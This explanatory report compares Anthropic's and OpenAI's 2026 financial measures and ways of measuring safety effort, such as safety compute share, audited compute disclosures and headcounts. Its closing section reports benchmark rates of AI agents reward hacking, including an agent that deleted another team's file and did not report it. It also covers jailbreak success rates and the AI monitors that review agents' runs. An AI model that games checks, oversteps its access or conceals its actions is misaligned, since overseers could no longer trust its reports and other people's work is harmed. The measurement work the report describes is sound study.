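Later revenue figures can be used to check earlier run rates. Anthropic's run rate had passed $47 billion in May, according to Fortune (2026), close to its second-quarter revenue times four, which was $46.2 billion. OpenAI's earlier figure was less accurate. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) says that in October the company reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before. Its third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion, or $40 billion a year. The earlier figure of $70 billion would have required monthly sales 75 percent above that quarter's average.

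Fortune also cautioned that the two companies may calculate their run rates differently. Sales through a partner are a common source of difference. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for a model and the provider keeps $20, the developer might report $100 (gross revenue) or $80 (net revenue). In *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026), Futurum Group advised investors to use net revenue and expected a gap between Anthropic's run rate and its official accounts.

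All three measures leave out what customers gain when prices fall. Anthropic estimated that price cuts and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. With the same usage and no price cuts or discounts, revenue would have grown by 52 percent instead of 47 percent. Cheaper access may be a success for a company with a duty to the public, but it appears in the accounts as slower growth.

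### What the adjusted margin excludes

Operating income is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before interest, tax and changes in the value of the company's financing. Operating margin is operating income as a share of revenue. An adjusted operating margin leaves out items chosen by the company. Anthropic leaves out stock-based compensation, which is pay in shares instead of cash, and non-cash charitable contributions. In the third quarter, the charitable item was about $2 billion for a programme that matches employees' donations.

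Cristian Dina's report *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (2026) gives the stock-based pay as $1.1 billion. A reader can use that figure to calculate the adjusted margin from the official loss.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Billions of dollars | Share of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 17.0 | 100% |
| Operating expenses | −17.5 | −103% |
| Operating loss | −0.6 | −3% |
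| Add back stock-based pay | +1.1 | +6% |
| Add back donation matching | +2.0 | +12% |
| Adjusted operating income | 2.5 | 15% |

The 15 percent margin was down from 19 percent in the second quarter, though Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, noted that adjusted profit rose slightly in dollars. In October, before the company had filed these accounts, Mowshowitz quoted a Bloomberg report of $16.8 billion in revenue and an 11 percent adjusted margin. The revenue figure hardly changed, so nearly all of the four-point difference must come from the costs or from which costs the company excluded. Because an early adjusted margin can change this much, it is a weak basis for a decision.

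Stock-based pay uses no cash, and excluding it makes quarters easier to compare because its size depends partly on when awards vest. But staff accept shares in place of salary, and existing shareholders bear the cost by owning a smaller part of the company. Anthropic's adjusted margin includes only about $0.6 billion of its $1.7 billion total personnel cost for the quarter.

Donation matching is harder to classify in a public benefit corporation. An investor can fairly ignore it when judging whether selling Claude is profitable, but a trustee judging what the company gives up for its mission has to count the $2 billion in donations. If the company treats the programme as part of its mission, the trustee should use the margin that counts the donations as a expense. That margin was about 3 percent excluding stock-based pay and minus 3 percent including it.

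Anthropic did not adjust for its expensive short-term compute, on which it spent $5.0 billion in the quarter. It named this spending and donation matching as the main reasons for its operating loss. The lack of an adjustment counts in favour of the measure, since the company could have argued that the extra expense was temporary.

### A $23.3 billion loss without a cash drain

Anthropic's net loss for the same quarter was $23.3 billion, more than its revenue. Of that, $21.9 billion came from revaluing convertible notes and similar financing. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. If a company borrows $100 million on a note that converts into one million shares, and the shares then rise from $100 to $300 each, the note is worth $300 million. A company that carries the note at its current value records a $200 million loss, which comes from investors valuing the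 company more highly and not from any cash it has paid out.

The revaluation still matters to the other shareholders, since the lender will receive $300 million of shares for $100 million. But it doesn't affect whether customers' payments cover the cost of serving them. Mowshowitz dismissed the first half's $80 billion loss for that reason, adding that the notes had effectively already been converted.

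Three official measures of Anthropic's business differed widely in the first nine months of 2026. The company had a net loss of $104.0 billion, an operating loss of $1.3 billion, and a cash inflow from operations of $6.6 billion. Revaluation accounted for $94.3 billion of the net loss. About $8.5 billion more came from other items below the operating line, nearly all in the first half. That sum is too large for an investor to dismiss as part of the revaluation, and the adjusted margin also excludes it.

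### Revenue per dollar of compute

Compute is Anthropic's largest expense. The company divides revenue by the cost of compute and infrastructure and calls the ratio "compute efficiency". The ratio fell from 2.08 in the second quarter to 1.72 in the third, when revenue was $16.956 billion and these costs were $9.863 billion. As a share of revenue, the costs rose from 48 percent to 58 percent.

The ratio has still improved greatly since late 2025. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, put it below 0.7 in the last quarter of 2025, when compute cost more than customers paid in total. The quarterly figures imply about 1.4 for the first quarter of 2026. The third-quarter fall reversed only part of that improvement, and the short-term compute explains much of the fall.

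The compute bill in this ratio covers training new models, running experiments and letting staff use Claude, as well as serving customers. The ratio therefore does not show gross margin, which is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of what the company sold. Readers who confuse the two can take a ratio of 1.72 to mean a gross margin of 42 percent. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that most of the first half's $8.9 billion bill went to research and development and less than a third went to serving customers.

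A third of $8.9 billion is about $3 billion, or 18 percent of first-half revenue. Anthropic kept at least 82 cents of each dollar after paying for the compute that served its customers, and 45 cents after paying for all its compute, including research. The 82 percent isn't a gross margin, because serving customers has other costs, such as support staff and payment fees.

Whether research belongs in the calculation depends on how long a model stays competitive. If customers would keep using today's Claude for ten years, training its successor is an investment, and the 82 cents is the better guide. If they would leave within months for a rival's newer model, research is a cost of keeping them. The AI market looks much more like the second case, so the company's ratio is useful as long as it isn't mistaken for the profit on each sale.

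The ratio can also improve for bad reasons. If Anthropic had cut $2 billion of research compute in the third quarter and kept the same revenue, the ratio would have risen to 2.16, its best yet. It would have risen by the same amount whether the company had cut waste, work on future products or safety research.

Revenue and compute cost also have to cover the same period. Anthropic's compute cost about $22 billion over the twelve months to September. Dividing the $80 billion October revenue run rate by that gives 3.7, while dividing a year's revenue by the same year's compute cost gives 1.6.

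### Commitments for compute

Anthropic reports the compute it has used as expenses, and what it has promised to buy or lease later as commitments. The commitments are far larger, at about $895.4 billion in the November 2 amendment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Set $602 Billion Revenue Test* (2026) gives a slightly higher total from the later prospectus. About half of the $895.4 billion falls before 2031 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045, so comparing the whole sum with one year's revenue makes little sense.

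The $69.8 billion of commitments due in the twelve months after September 30 is more informative. Anthropic's third-quarter compute expenses were $39.5 billion annualized, so the commitments alone suggest an increase of more than 75%. If all of them became compute expenses in that year, Anthropic would need revenue of about $120 billion, 50% above its October run rate, to keep the ratio at 1.72. This estimate is rough because Anthropic may spread the cost of equipment over several years and may buy more compute on short notice.

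Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. That is enough to pay the first year's commitments twice, but only a third of those due before 2031. The rest has to come from customers or new investors. Anthropic has committed $65 to its suppliers for each dollar of contracted revenue still to come.

Price is part of the reason for signing such contracts. Anthropic says that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals, and it plans to replace the short-term compute as new data centres open. If short-term compute cost 50 percent more, an invented figure, the $5.0 billion bill would have been $3.3 billion at long-term prices, and the third quarter's operating loss would have become a profit of $1.1 billion.

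A long-term contract saves money only if the company needs more than two-thirds of the capacity it reserved. Under the same assumption, a company that came to need only half of that capacity would pay $2.5 billion on short-term contracts but still $3.3 billion on long-term ones. Readers therefore have to consider current margins and future commitments together, because a company can raise its margin this year by agreeing to payments that will hurt it if demand falls.

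Whether spending commitments can be cancelled also matters. Tully counted $630 billion in seven contracts in the original October filing and found that 70 percent of it, $441 billion, was non-cancellable. Suppliers carry some of the risk. In one $63 billion arrangement, several banks and Blackstone will fund a company that buys Broadcom's chips and leases them to Anthropic. Dina reported that Broadcom will absorb losses if Anthropic defaults, which protects the lenders but doesn't release Anthropic from its lease payments.

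Cash flow will soon become a more important measure of Anthropic's spending. The company spent only $482 million on buildings and equipment in the first half of 2026 because it mostly rented capacity. Tully noted that it now intends to buy the chips for some data centres, and chips and other equipment account for about 80 percent of such a centre's cost. Anthropic pays for equipment upfront but records the expense over the years of use, so its cash could fall sharply while its operating margin barely changed.

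### The floor under model development

Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, said in a May 2026 interview, transcribed in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, that the company divides its compute among developing models, speeding up employees' own work, and serving customers. Teams make a case for how they would use more compute, and the company compares the likely returns. Anthropic can move capacity between these uses fairly quickly because its software can run on three families of chips.

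Rao said Anthropic has a level of compute for model development that "we will not go below", even if this makes it harder to serve customers. He also said that the compute employees use could bring in billions of dollars if the company sold it instead. Anthropic's revenue therefore depends partly on how much compute it chooses not to sell, and a quarter of slower growth could mean that it kept compute for research rather than meeting customer demand.

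Rao's reason for the floor was commercial. He thinks the best models earn extremely high returns, especially from businesses, so staying at the frontier is worth more than today's sales. He gave no figure for the floor, and outsiders can't tell whether the company has ever been close to it. The floor protects compute for model development in general, so it doesn't show how much of that compute goes to safety.

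It does show that Anthropic can protect a use of compute from quarterly sales targets when it thinks the long-term reason is good enough. A trustee could reasonably ask which other uses have a guaranteed minimum.

Rao said that a company goes out of business if its forecast leads it to buy too much compute, and can't serve its customers or stay at the frontier if it buys too little. Small differences in weekly growth compound into very different needs a year or two later, and nobody can order a gigawatt of capacity for next week. He said he spent 30 to 40 percent of his time on compute. By September his company was paying a premium for capacity it hadn't reserved and had committed hundreds of billions of dollars to capacity it didn't yet need.

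### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI isn't publicly traded, and its latest results became public through press reports on investor documents. Third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion, nearly 50 percent more than in the second quarter and almost three times the year-earlier figure, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Because the loss grew more slowly than revenue, the adjusted margin improved from minus 150 to minus 109 percent.

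OpenAI's adjusted loss also leaves out stock-based pay, which was $2.6 billion. The table includes that cost for both companies but still leaves out Anthropic's donation matching.

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | Nearly 50% | 47% |
| Adjusted operating result | −$10.9 billion | $2.5 billion |
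| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |
| Stock-based pay left out | $2.6 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Margin with stock-based pay counted | −135% | 8% |

Adding the two losses to revenue gives OpenAI operating costs of about $23.5 billion. The true figure may be higher, because OpenAI's adjustments may leave out items other than stock-based pay. Anthropic's operating costs were $17.5 billion, including donations. OpenAI spent at least a third more than Anthropic and earned about 40 percent less.

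The companies' definitions would have to differ by more than $13 billion to close the gap between their adjusted results, so we can conclude that Anthropic was closer to profit. Finer comparisons are unreliable. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026) pointed out that the dollar loss follows from the reported margin and revenue, both of which are rounded. An operating loss also differs from cash spent, so investors can't use the $10.9 billion figure to work out how soon OpenAI will need more money. Without OpenAI's compute bill under Anthropic's definition, nobody can calculate a ratio for OpenAI to compare with the 1.72.

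### What a cap or a benefit duty changes

Companies with a profit cap or a benefit duty calculate revenue, margin and compute cost the same way as any other company, but a cap changes who owns the profit. Each dollar above OpenAI's old caps would have gone to the nonprofit, which now gets about 26 cents of it. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund gets about 5 cents of each dollar, and other shareholders keep the rest.

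The same growth rate means something different for the public at each company. Above its cap, OpenAI's growth would have almost directly measured the money going to its mission, though not what that money achieved. At Anthropic today, growth mainly makes shareholders richer, so any argument that it serves humanity has to depend on what the company does with its position.

In that argument, revenue pays for the compute that keeps Anthropic's models at the frontier, where Dario Amodei's "race to the top" works best. Revenue also makes the company less dependent on investors who might press it for quick returns. On this view, a trustee should welcome the rise in quarterly revenue from $1.4 billion to $17.0 billion within a year, much as a hospital's trustees welcome a surplus that pays for a new ward.

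Critics can answer that the business meant to serve the mission has started to shape it. The commitments due in the year from October 2026 average about $17.5 billion a quarter, more than Anthropic's total revenue in the third quarter. If the board held back a dangerous model for several months, the company would still owe most of that money. The directors could still legally put the public first, but doing so would cost the company far more than before it signed the contracts. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as an attempt to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company, and thinks it plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

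OpenAI has faced a similar complaint about advertising. Sam Altman had called advertisements in ChatGPT a last resort, and Landymore treats their arrival in February 2026 as the betrayal of a core promise. In August OpenAI said its advertising business was on course to bring in $1 billion a year, about 2.5 percent of its annualized third-quarter revenue. That does little to close a loss of $10.9 billion a quarter, which weakens any defense of the advertisements as a way to pay for free access.

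Revenue that a company turns away is better evidence on this dispute than revenue it earns. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Finding and removing those customers will improve the company's conduct but make its growth look worse. A director could ask every quarter for that estimate and for the revenue the company gave up by enforcing its rules.

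## Measuring how much goes into safety

Anthropic's floor for model development protects both research that makes models more powerful and research that makes them safer. To separate the two, analysts use the safety compute share, which is the fraction of a stated compute total that goes to safety work. It is an input measure, like the number of safety staff or the safety budget, and it depends heavily on which total the company chooses and which work it counts as safety.

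### Anthropic's 6 percent

In September 2026, days after Dario Amodei called on leading developers to slow down together, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The measurements cover how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. Anthropic describes compute as "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

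Safety research took about 6 percent of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development (R&D) from July 13 to July 20. The R&D total excludes compute used to serve customers. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic called the estimate conservative because it excludes work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the compute used to run safety classifiers, which are programs that screen a model's use for danger. If, hypothetically, the mixed work took another 10 percent of R&D compute, including it would raise the safety share to about 16 percent.

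The company's accounts allow a rough dollar estimate of the compute used for safety research. In the first half of 2026, less than a third of the compute bill went to serving customers. If R&D took two-thirds of the $9.9 billion third-quarter bill, and that July week was typical, safety research used about $400 million of compute in the quarter, or 4 percent of the whole bill.

The week may not have been typical, because developers train large models in bursts. Suppose safety research uses 6 units of compute a week and capability research uses 94. If a big training run doubles the capability figure to 188, the safety share falls from 6 percent to about 3 percent, even though safety research still uses 6 units. An average over a quarter or a year would depend less on the timing of training runs.

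Anthropic also cautioned that safety research often needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so the share doesn't represent its whole effort. This is plausible, since a researcher can design a test for deception, or read through a model's answers looking for signs of it, with very little computing. But the same caveat would apply equally to a share of 1 percent, so it doesn't show that 6 percent is enough.

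Press reports differ on what a second figure in the disclosure, 12 percent, measures. IT之家 describes it as safety's share of the compute used in AI-driven research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as AI-driven research's share of all R&D compute. The second reading is more likely, because Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents, and setting such a limit would require measuring that share. Readers who take the 12 percent as a safety figure could credit Anthropic with twice the 6 percent it reported.

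The 6 percent is Anthropic's own count. The company plans to let embedded evaluators monitor measures like this one. These evaluators are outside assessors with access comparable to that of its staff.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

Three years earlier, in July 2023, OpenAI made a much larger promise. It set up a "superalignment" team, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out within four years how people could control AI far more intelligent than themselves. It pledged this work 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years (Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*).

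The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. OpenAI dissolved the team that month and moved its work into other research groups. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

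The wording of the pledge makes it hard to say exactly how far OpenAI fell short. Suppose the company had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023, so that the pledge covered 20,000. If OpenAI had a million chips by 2027, those 20,000 would be 2 percent of its compute, though many people who heard "20 percent" would have expected 200,000. The pledge also ran "over four years" with no amount set for any one year, so OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing in 2024, promised the rest for 2027, and claimed to be on schedule.

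The refused requests are therefore stronger evidence against OpenAI than the missing percentage. A company that meant to deliver most of the compute later would still have had little reason to turn down a small team's requests at the start, or to dissolve the team. OpenAI could answer that safety work in its other groups should count towards the 20 percent, but to test that claim, an outsider would need a list of the work and the compute it used. OpenAI's latest public results, the third-quarter figures that reached the press, cover revenue, losses and stock-based pay, so nobody can derive a safety share from them.

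Anthropic's 6 percent and OpenAI's promised 20 percent are shares of different totals, so comparing them doesn't show that Anthropic does less than OpenAI promised. OpenAI's percentage applied to all the compute it had secured by one date in 2023, including compute for customers. Anthropic's applies to the R&D compute it used in one week of 2026, when the industry had far more chips.

### Disclosures that an auditor could check

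A standard form of reporting would remove much of this confusion. The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its forecasts of AI progress, has proposed one in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026). Companies would regularly report how they use their compute and let outside auditors verify the reports. An auditor would have to confirm that the compute it can see is split as reported and that the company has no hidden compute doing something else.

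The project mainly aims to slow AI development, which it calls pacing. Lifland argues that nearly every rule short of switching the chips off depends on such disclosures, because a company could break the rule on computers that nobody monitors. He says he has medium confidence in these arguments. A trustee who doesn't want to slow AI could still use the same reports to check a promise like OpenAI's.

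Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out how a company would produce one:

1. It logs every job on its chips, with the hours used, the type of chip, the person or program responsible, and details such as the model or the data.
2. It converts the hours on different chips into one unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100. If a newer chip does the work of 2.5 H100s, 1,000 hours on it count as 2,500.
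3. People and AI systems sort the jobs into categories, and the company estimates how much compute stood idle.
4. The company publishes the split, perhaps every two weeks, with its method and an estimate of the error. An auditor then checks it.

The published report would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that the company classed as non-capabilities work. Projects that used more compute would be more likely to be selected, so large ones would be hard to hide. If one mislabelled project used 10 percent of the compute in that category, 30 independent draws would miss it only about 4 percent of the time. They would miss a project that used 1 percent about 74 percent of the time, though less compute would then be mislabelled.

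Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an invented company. It uses 64 percent of its compute for capabilities R&D, 4 percent for other R&D, 4 percent for safeguard classifiers that check for misuse, and 19 percent for serving customers. Another 2 percent both serves customers and feeds back into training, and 7 percent is idle. The company's safety share of compute has at least four possible values, depending on what its managers count.

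| What counts as safety | Stated total | Calculation | Safety compute share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Other R&D | All R&D | 4 ÷ (64 + 4) | 5.9% |
| Other R&D | All compute | 4 ÷ 100 | 4% |
| Other R&D and classifiers | All compute | 8 ÷ 100 | 8% |
| Other R&D and classifiers | All R&D and classifiers | 8 ÷ (64 + 4 + 4) | 11.1% |

Anthropic's July figure uses the first method, which leaves out classifiers. That is debatable, since classifiers protect the public directly. But the compute classifiers use grows with the number of customers, so a company that counted them could report that safety's share of all R&D and classifier compute was rising even if its researchers got no more chips.

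Safety's share of R&D can also rise because other research shrinks. In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) show the same company after it has cut capabilities R&D to 19 percent of its compute. Other R&D rises to 11 percent, classifiers to 11 percent and customers to 51 percent. Safety's share of R&D increases from 6 to 37 percent. If the company had given all the freed compute to customers and left other R&D at 4 percent, that share would still have reached 17 percent with no additional compute for safety. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on capabilities R&D from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement, by a year. Such a cap slows progress whether or not the freed compute goes to safety, so a company should report the amount of safety compute alongside its share.

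According to the proposal, its basic method would not withstand a company determined to cheat, but extra measures could let auditors limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the error is small compared with the 64 percent for capabilities R&D but larger than the 4 percent for other R&D. In that case, auditors could enforce a cap on capabilities work but could not confirm that a small safety share had doubled.

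Under the proposal, the disclosures would also carry legal risk. A company would first include them in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move them into financial filings or another channel with real liability. OpenAI's pledge carried no comparable legal risk.

### What counts as capabilities work

Every share in the table depends on a judgment about which research makes models more capable. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. The boundary is hard to draw. For example, training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something its user didn't want, and also makes it a better product.

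*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) tries to provide a definition that regulators could apply. The definition is meant to meet three conditions: limiting the work it covers should slow AI progress substantially, companies shouldn't be able to escape it by relabelling their projects, and reasonable experts should usually agree on how to classify a given project.

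The simplest definition that meets all three would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower one because it leaves companies free to spend compute on safety. They also want to protect outside access to models because it distributes power and shows more people what the models can do. In doubtful cases they would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss real capabilities work, and they treat activities that use little compute as negligible.

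Those choices make sense for slowing AI, but they distort a measure of safety effort. Counting doubtful projects as capabilities work makes the safety share too low. Ignoring work that uses little compute distorts the measure even more, because Anthropic says that much safety research uses little compute. Ten people who spend a year looking for flaws in a company's safety case might use almost no compute but change its decision to release a model.

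The share can also be too high. Westover and Sheffield discuss excluding both narrow product development and narrow safety work from capabilities activities. Under such a rule, a company could count a new billing tool and a test for deception in the same category. If half of the 4 percent in the example were product work, safety's share of R&D would be 3 percent instead of 6. A trustee should therefore ask for separate lines for safety work and mixed work, so that readers can see how much the total depends on the doubtful cases.

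### Where extra safety compute should come from

If a board decides that 5 percent of compute is too little for safety, it has to take the extra from capability research or from customers, and the company gives up something different in each case. The economist Li Gan has modeled this decision mathematically.

In Gan's model, a developer starts by devoting 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to serving customers. Its total compute doubles every six months. AI takes 18 months to go from automating a coder's job to outperforming top experts, and the danger of losing control of it lasts throughout. Part of the danger builds up with each month a powerful model is in use, and part comes with each gain in capability, no matter how slowly the gain arrives. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger.

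The pace of capability research in the model is

pace = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

where F is the capability already reached, φ(F) is how productive a model of that capability is as a researcher, K is total compute, x is the share in capability research, and ε is 0.5. Because of the exponent, research slows by less than its compute shrinks. Suppose the board raises the safety share from 5 to 10 percent. If customers give up the five points, every new capability still arrives on its original date. If capability research gives them up, its share falls from 50 to 45 percent and its pace falls by about 5 percent, since the square root of 0.9 is 0.95.

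Slowing capability research gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate. It also delays the better models that customers are waiting for, and the day when the research ends and frees its compute. Gan finds that where extra safety compute should come from depends on how much of this freed compute customers can use. If the customer share after the research ends is above 63.5 percent, taking the compute from customers sacrifices less. Below that, some should come from capability research as well.

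Customers would have 95 percent of the compute if they could use everything freed from capability research, and 45 percent if they could use none of it. Their share passes the threshold if they can use at least 37 percent of the freed compute. It isn't obvious that they could, because chips built for training might suit customers badly.

It also depends on the developer's starting point. Gan points to a frontier lab whose 2026 accounts show that at most 27 percent of its compute spending went to serving paying customers. Because so much of the lab's compute is in research, a cut there causes less delay, and capability research becomes the cheaper source even if customers could use all of the freed compute. The baseline case for charging customers therefore doesn't apply to that lab.

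In Gan's model, a regulator can take up to 11.5 percent of the services that customers would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. The regulator can also spend more of the safety compute early, when the knowledge can protect more of the period. With both measures, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. If the starting probability is 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent.

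In both cases, the policy cuts H, the total danger over the whole period, by almost half. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a fall from 75 to 51 percent means that H falls from 1.39 to 0.71. For the other pair, H falls from 0.29 to 0.15. The starting probability in each case is an assumption. Gan describes the numbers as a scenario built from judgements about risk, so the 24-point fall is not a forecast of what safety compute would achieve.

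The model assumes that safety learning depends on safety's share of compute, a link that a trustee would most like to test. If Anthropic is right that safety research often needs little compute, extra chips may add little. Gan considers a related case, in which much safety progress happens without dedicated compute, and finds that slowing capability research is then more attractive because it gives that progress more time. Anthropic's caveat can therefore be a reason to accept a low safety share, but in this model it also strengthens the case for slowing down.

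Among the rules Gan tested, committing early to a constant share for safety had little downside unless the safety work also advanced capability. This may reassure a board that hesitates to fix a share before anyone knows which safety methods will work. Mixed work is again the difficult case, this time because it makes the downside of a commitment hard to predict.

### Staff and money

Compute is only one input to research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models progress in AI software as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and compute is wasted without good ideas to test. If safety research followed the same formula, which is only an assumption, doubling its compute alone would raise progress by 37 percent, doubling its staff alone would raise it by 46 percent, and doubling both would double it.

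A headcount therefore adds information that the compute share misses, and it has revealed real changes. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who later founded the AI Futures Project, told Fortune that the number of people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. His count is more than two years old, comes from a critic, and depends on whom he regarded as working on AGI safety. A company could report a much higher number by including the staff who protect the public by removing abusive users.

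AI has also made headcounts harder to interpret. Claude leads about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI R&D work, according to the September disclosure. A safety team of 50 people who direct thousands of AI agents may get more done than a team of 100 did a year earlier, so a company could be expanding its safety work or neglecting it while its headcount stays constant. A trustee may learn more from departures than from the total, particularly when senior people leave and give reasons, as Leike did.

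A budget measures staff and compute in dollars, but compute dominates the total. Suppose a developer spends $6 billion a quarter on R&D compute, with 6 percent going to safety, and $1 billion on research staff, a quarter of whom work on safety. Safety then gets $360 million of compute and $250 million of pay, or 8.7 percent of the R&D budget in total. The company could truthfully advertise that safety gets 25 percent of its research staff, 9 percent of its R&D budget or 6 percent of its R&D compute.

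Prices also affect safety budgets. If the developer ran its safety experiments on short-term compute that cost 50 percent more, its safety compute spending would rise from $360 million to $540 million with no extra experiments. A rising share price can likewise increase the cost of new stock awards even if the staff and their work don't change.

A budget target still helps the public see whether a company's priorities have changed. Gan cites a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for developers to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6 percent covers only compute, and for a narrower range of work, so it doesn't measure how far the company is from that target. But the gap is wide enough that a board that accepted the target would have to explain it.

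The share of resources a company puts into safety is most safely used to compare the company with its own past, with the share counted the same way each time. If safety's share of Anthropic's compute fell from 6 to 3 percent over a full year, and the amount of safety compute also fell, trustees would have good reason to ask why. They couldn't conclude that its models had become more dangerous, because the researchers might have found methods that needed less compute.

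The history of OpenAI's team suggests that trustees could also ask what share of the compute requested by safety researchers the company refused, and why. If a company grants every serious request, 6 percent may be all that its researchers can use, and the board should consider hiring more of them. Even a 20 percent share may be too small if the company refuses half of what they request.

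## Measuring safety results

A board needs outcome measures to know whether its company's models have become safer, even if it gives its safety researchers everything they ask for. The evidence available in 2026 comes from tests of how models behave, records of what AI agents do in daily work, incident reports, and the company's own account of which commitments it has kept and how much risk remains. These sources can conflict. For example, Anthropic's newest models did well in an outside test of cheating in December, four months after the company had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (AI acting against its developers' intentions).

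### Cheating in tests

A run is one attempt by an AI agent at a task, from the first instruction until it stops. A rate per run is the share of runs in which something happens, so an agent that cheats in 3 of 100 runs has a cheating rate of 3 percent.

The security start-up Gray Swan began publishing such rates on December 1, 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. Cheating here means reward hacking, in which an agent passes the check on a task without doing what the task was for. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting what it had done.

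| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models that anyone can download | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario only five times, which leaves wide margins of error. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so a gap of two or three points between rivals could be due to chance. But the gap between 4.1 and 62.8 percent is far too large to be due to chance. A board can probably learn most by comparing a model with its predecessor on the same test. Anthropic's rate, for example, fell from 14.1 percent with Claude Opus 5 to 4.1 percent with Opus 5.5.

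An average over scenarios can hide where a model cheats. A model scores 4 percent if it cheats in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24, or if it cheats in 4 percent of the runs of every scenario. In the first case engineers can find the flaw and users can avoid it, but in the second the model might cheat anywhere. Gray Swan publishes its results for each environment, so a trustee can check whether the cheating is concentrated or spread out.

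Attack success rates also depend on whether they are counted per attempt or per attacker. For chemical and biological weapons, Gray Swan reports the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards, which is 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons. But an attacker can try again, and if every attempt had the same independent chance, at least one of 50 would succeed about half the time. In Gray Swan's public red-teaming, where volunteers try to break models' safeguards, 2.8 percent of attempts succeeded, but 26 percent of participants succeeded at least once.

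A cheating rate includes only detected cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable, so it uses tasks with known loopholes that a program can monitor. The UK government's AI Security Institute uses an AI monitor to review what agents did. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. NIST, the US standards institute, gives a similar warning about its own counts.

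The measured rate of cheating can depend heavily on how hard an auditor looks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) cites two earlier audits, one that found cheating in 0.3 percent of logs and another that found it in 3.4 percent of successful runs. Kouremetis's own audit of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks found it in 37.1 percent of successful runs. The audits covered different models and did not all divide by the same total. Agents in his study passed 41.5 percent of runs, but only 26.1 percent without cheating, so passes won by cheating made up about 15 percent of all runs. A company could truthfully report either 37 or 15 percent for the same behaviour. It could also lower the figure by changing the instructions. Under the strictest of three prompts, a third measure of cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, although four models cheated more.

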